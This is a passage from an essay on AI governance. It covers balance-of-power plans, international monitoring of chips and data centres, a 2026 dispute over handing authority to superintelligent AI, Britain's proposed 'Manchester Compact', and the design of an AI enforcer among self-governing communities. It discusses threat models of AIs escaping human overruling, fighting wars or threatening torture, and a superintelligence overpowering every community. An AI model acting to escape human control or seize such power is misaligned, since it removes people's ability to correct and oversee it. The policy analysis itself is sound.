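A developer who kept the new AI would face a conflict with the rest of the world and lose. How small the improvements must be for this to hold depends on the developer's share of the world's computer chips. Suppose an AI's strength is its ability multiplied by the number of chips it runs on. A developer with a tenth of the chips couldn't win unless its new AI was more than nine times as able as everyone else's. With half of the chips, it could win with any improvement.

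Dickens gives the approach perhaps a 1 to 10 percent chance of preventing the first builder from keeping the AI, and doubts that it would help with malicious owners. The approach would also still need an enforcer. Progress has to be slow, so countries would need a binding treaty, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down anyone who cheated. Dickens thinks a treaty to stop building dangerous AI would be safer and no harder to get.

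He adds two problems that would remain even if the plan worked. First, a balance of power among people wouldn't protect those who have no AI to defend them, such as chickens on factory farms and many digital minds. Second, many powerful AIs with different goals might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten to torture someone to get their way and then carry out the threat.

Enforcement may be possible without a central enforcer for some purposes. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode, describe "Plan A", an agreement among the countries that control major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. About 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring hardware might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one. The people who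 proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Rodriguez and Cox also report one estimate that the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent even with such an agreement in place.

Communities could watch each other's data centres in this way and stop anyone from secretly building a rival superintelligence. But they couldn't use this monitoring to find a daughter whose family has locked her in her room. If each community had its own AI and there was no higher authority, her community's AI would probably help to keep her there. She would do better with an AI of her own, but her parents, the elders and the neighbours would have theirs too. She would need help from outside, and if people joined together to provide that help for everyone, they would have created an enforcer again.

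### What the companies and governments say

In November 2026 the dispute about handover reached the heads of the AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also listed remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people will want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He had also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

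Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes." According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he didn't address his earlier remarks.

Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams doubts it because of what Amodei has written, and also points out that support for handover is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with much influence at Anthropic.

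Most of the remarks Mills lists concern particular tasks, and a person can want AI to do those and still oppose government by AI. The imagined economy is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though describing such an economy doesn't amount to recommending it. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains instead that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

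People who sincerely oppose a handover still need a way to avoid it. Mowshowitz thinks the companies don't have a way, and sums up their position as "The Plan is No Plan." He also objects that the alternatives to a handover are either worse or unstable. That objection fits designs that rely on a balance of strength, since one sudden improvement could end the balance. It fits a human court less well, because a court could last for centuries while the AI ignored it.

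Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says organizations have succeeded in recent decades by giving more of themselves over to machines. If that continues, communities that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

Governments have begun to take a position too. In the British Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on November 30, Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and said that elected governments must shape AI's future. Britain wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

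- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

The first guardrail would rule out an enforcer that nobody can overrule, but the government's own institute had just said that nobody knows how to guarantee human control. The guardrail also doesn't specify which humans should be in control, so a few officials who had captured the enforcer could claim to satisfy it.

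### Strong enough for one community, too weak for all of them

Hardly anyone designed these plans for an archipelago of self-governing communities. Naam wants to prevent tyranny, Dickens wants to preserve civil liberties, and Burnham wants to monitor AI companies. None of their plans has to enforce a person's right to leave, for example by getting a nineteen-year-old out of a house whose owners won't let her go.

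To protect the right to leave, the enforcer has to act inside a community, quickly and against the wishes of its rulers. Someone trying to leave can't wait for a vote or an appeal. The AI could therefore let any adult out at once, with the court hearing objections afterwards, but need human approval to keep anyone in. If the AI was wrong to let someone go, that person could usually come back. Closing a border would require the approval of all three AIs and a human assembly, though in an epidemic many people could die during that delay.

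The communities would also need a way to make the enforcer accept their amendments. In the example with 100 communities, it should be strong enough to defeat any 33 of them but not 67. It could then stop an invasion by a minority, but a majority large enough to change the rules could defeat it if it refused the change. The communities could set this limit if the enforcer's strength depended on its number of drones, because they could count the drones. They probably couldn't set it for a superintelligence, which might find a way to defeat all 100 communities with the equipment it needed to defeat one.
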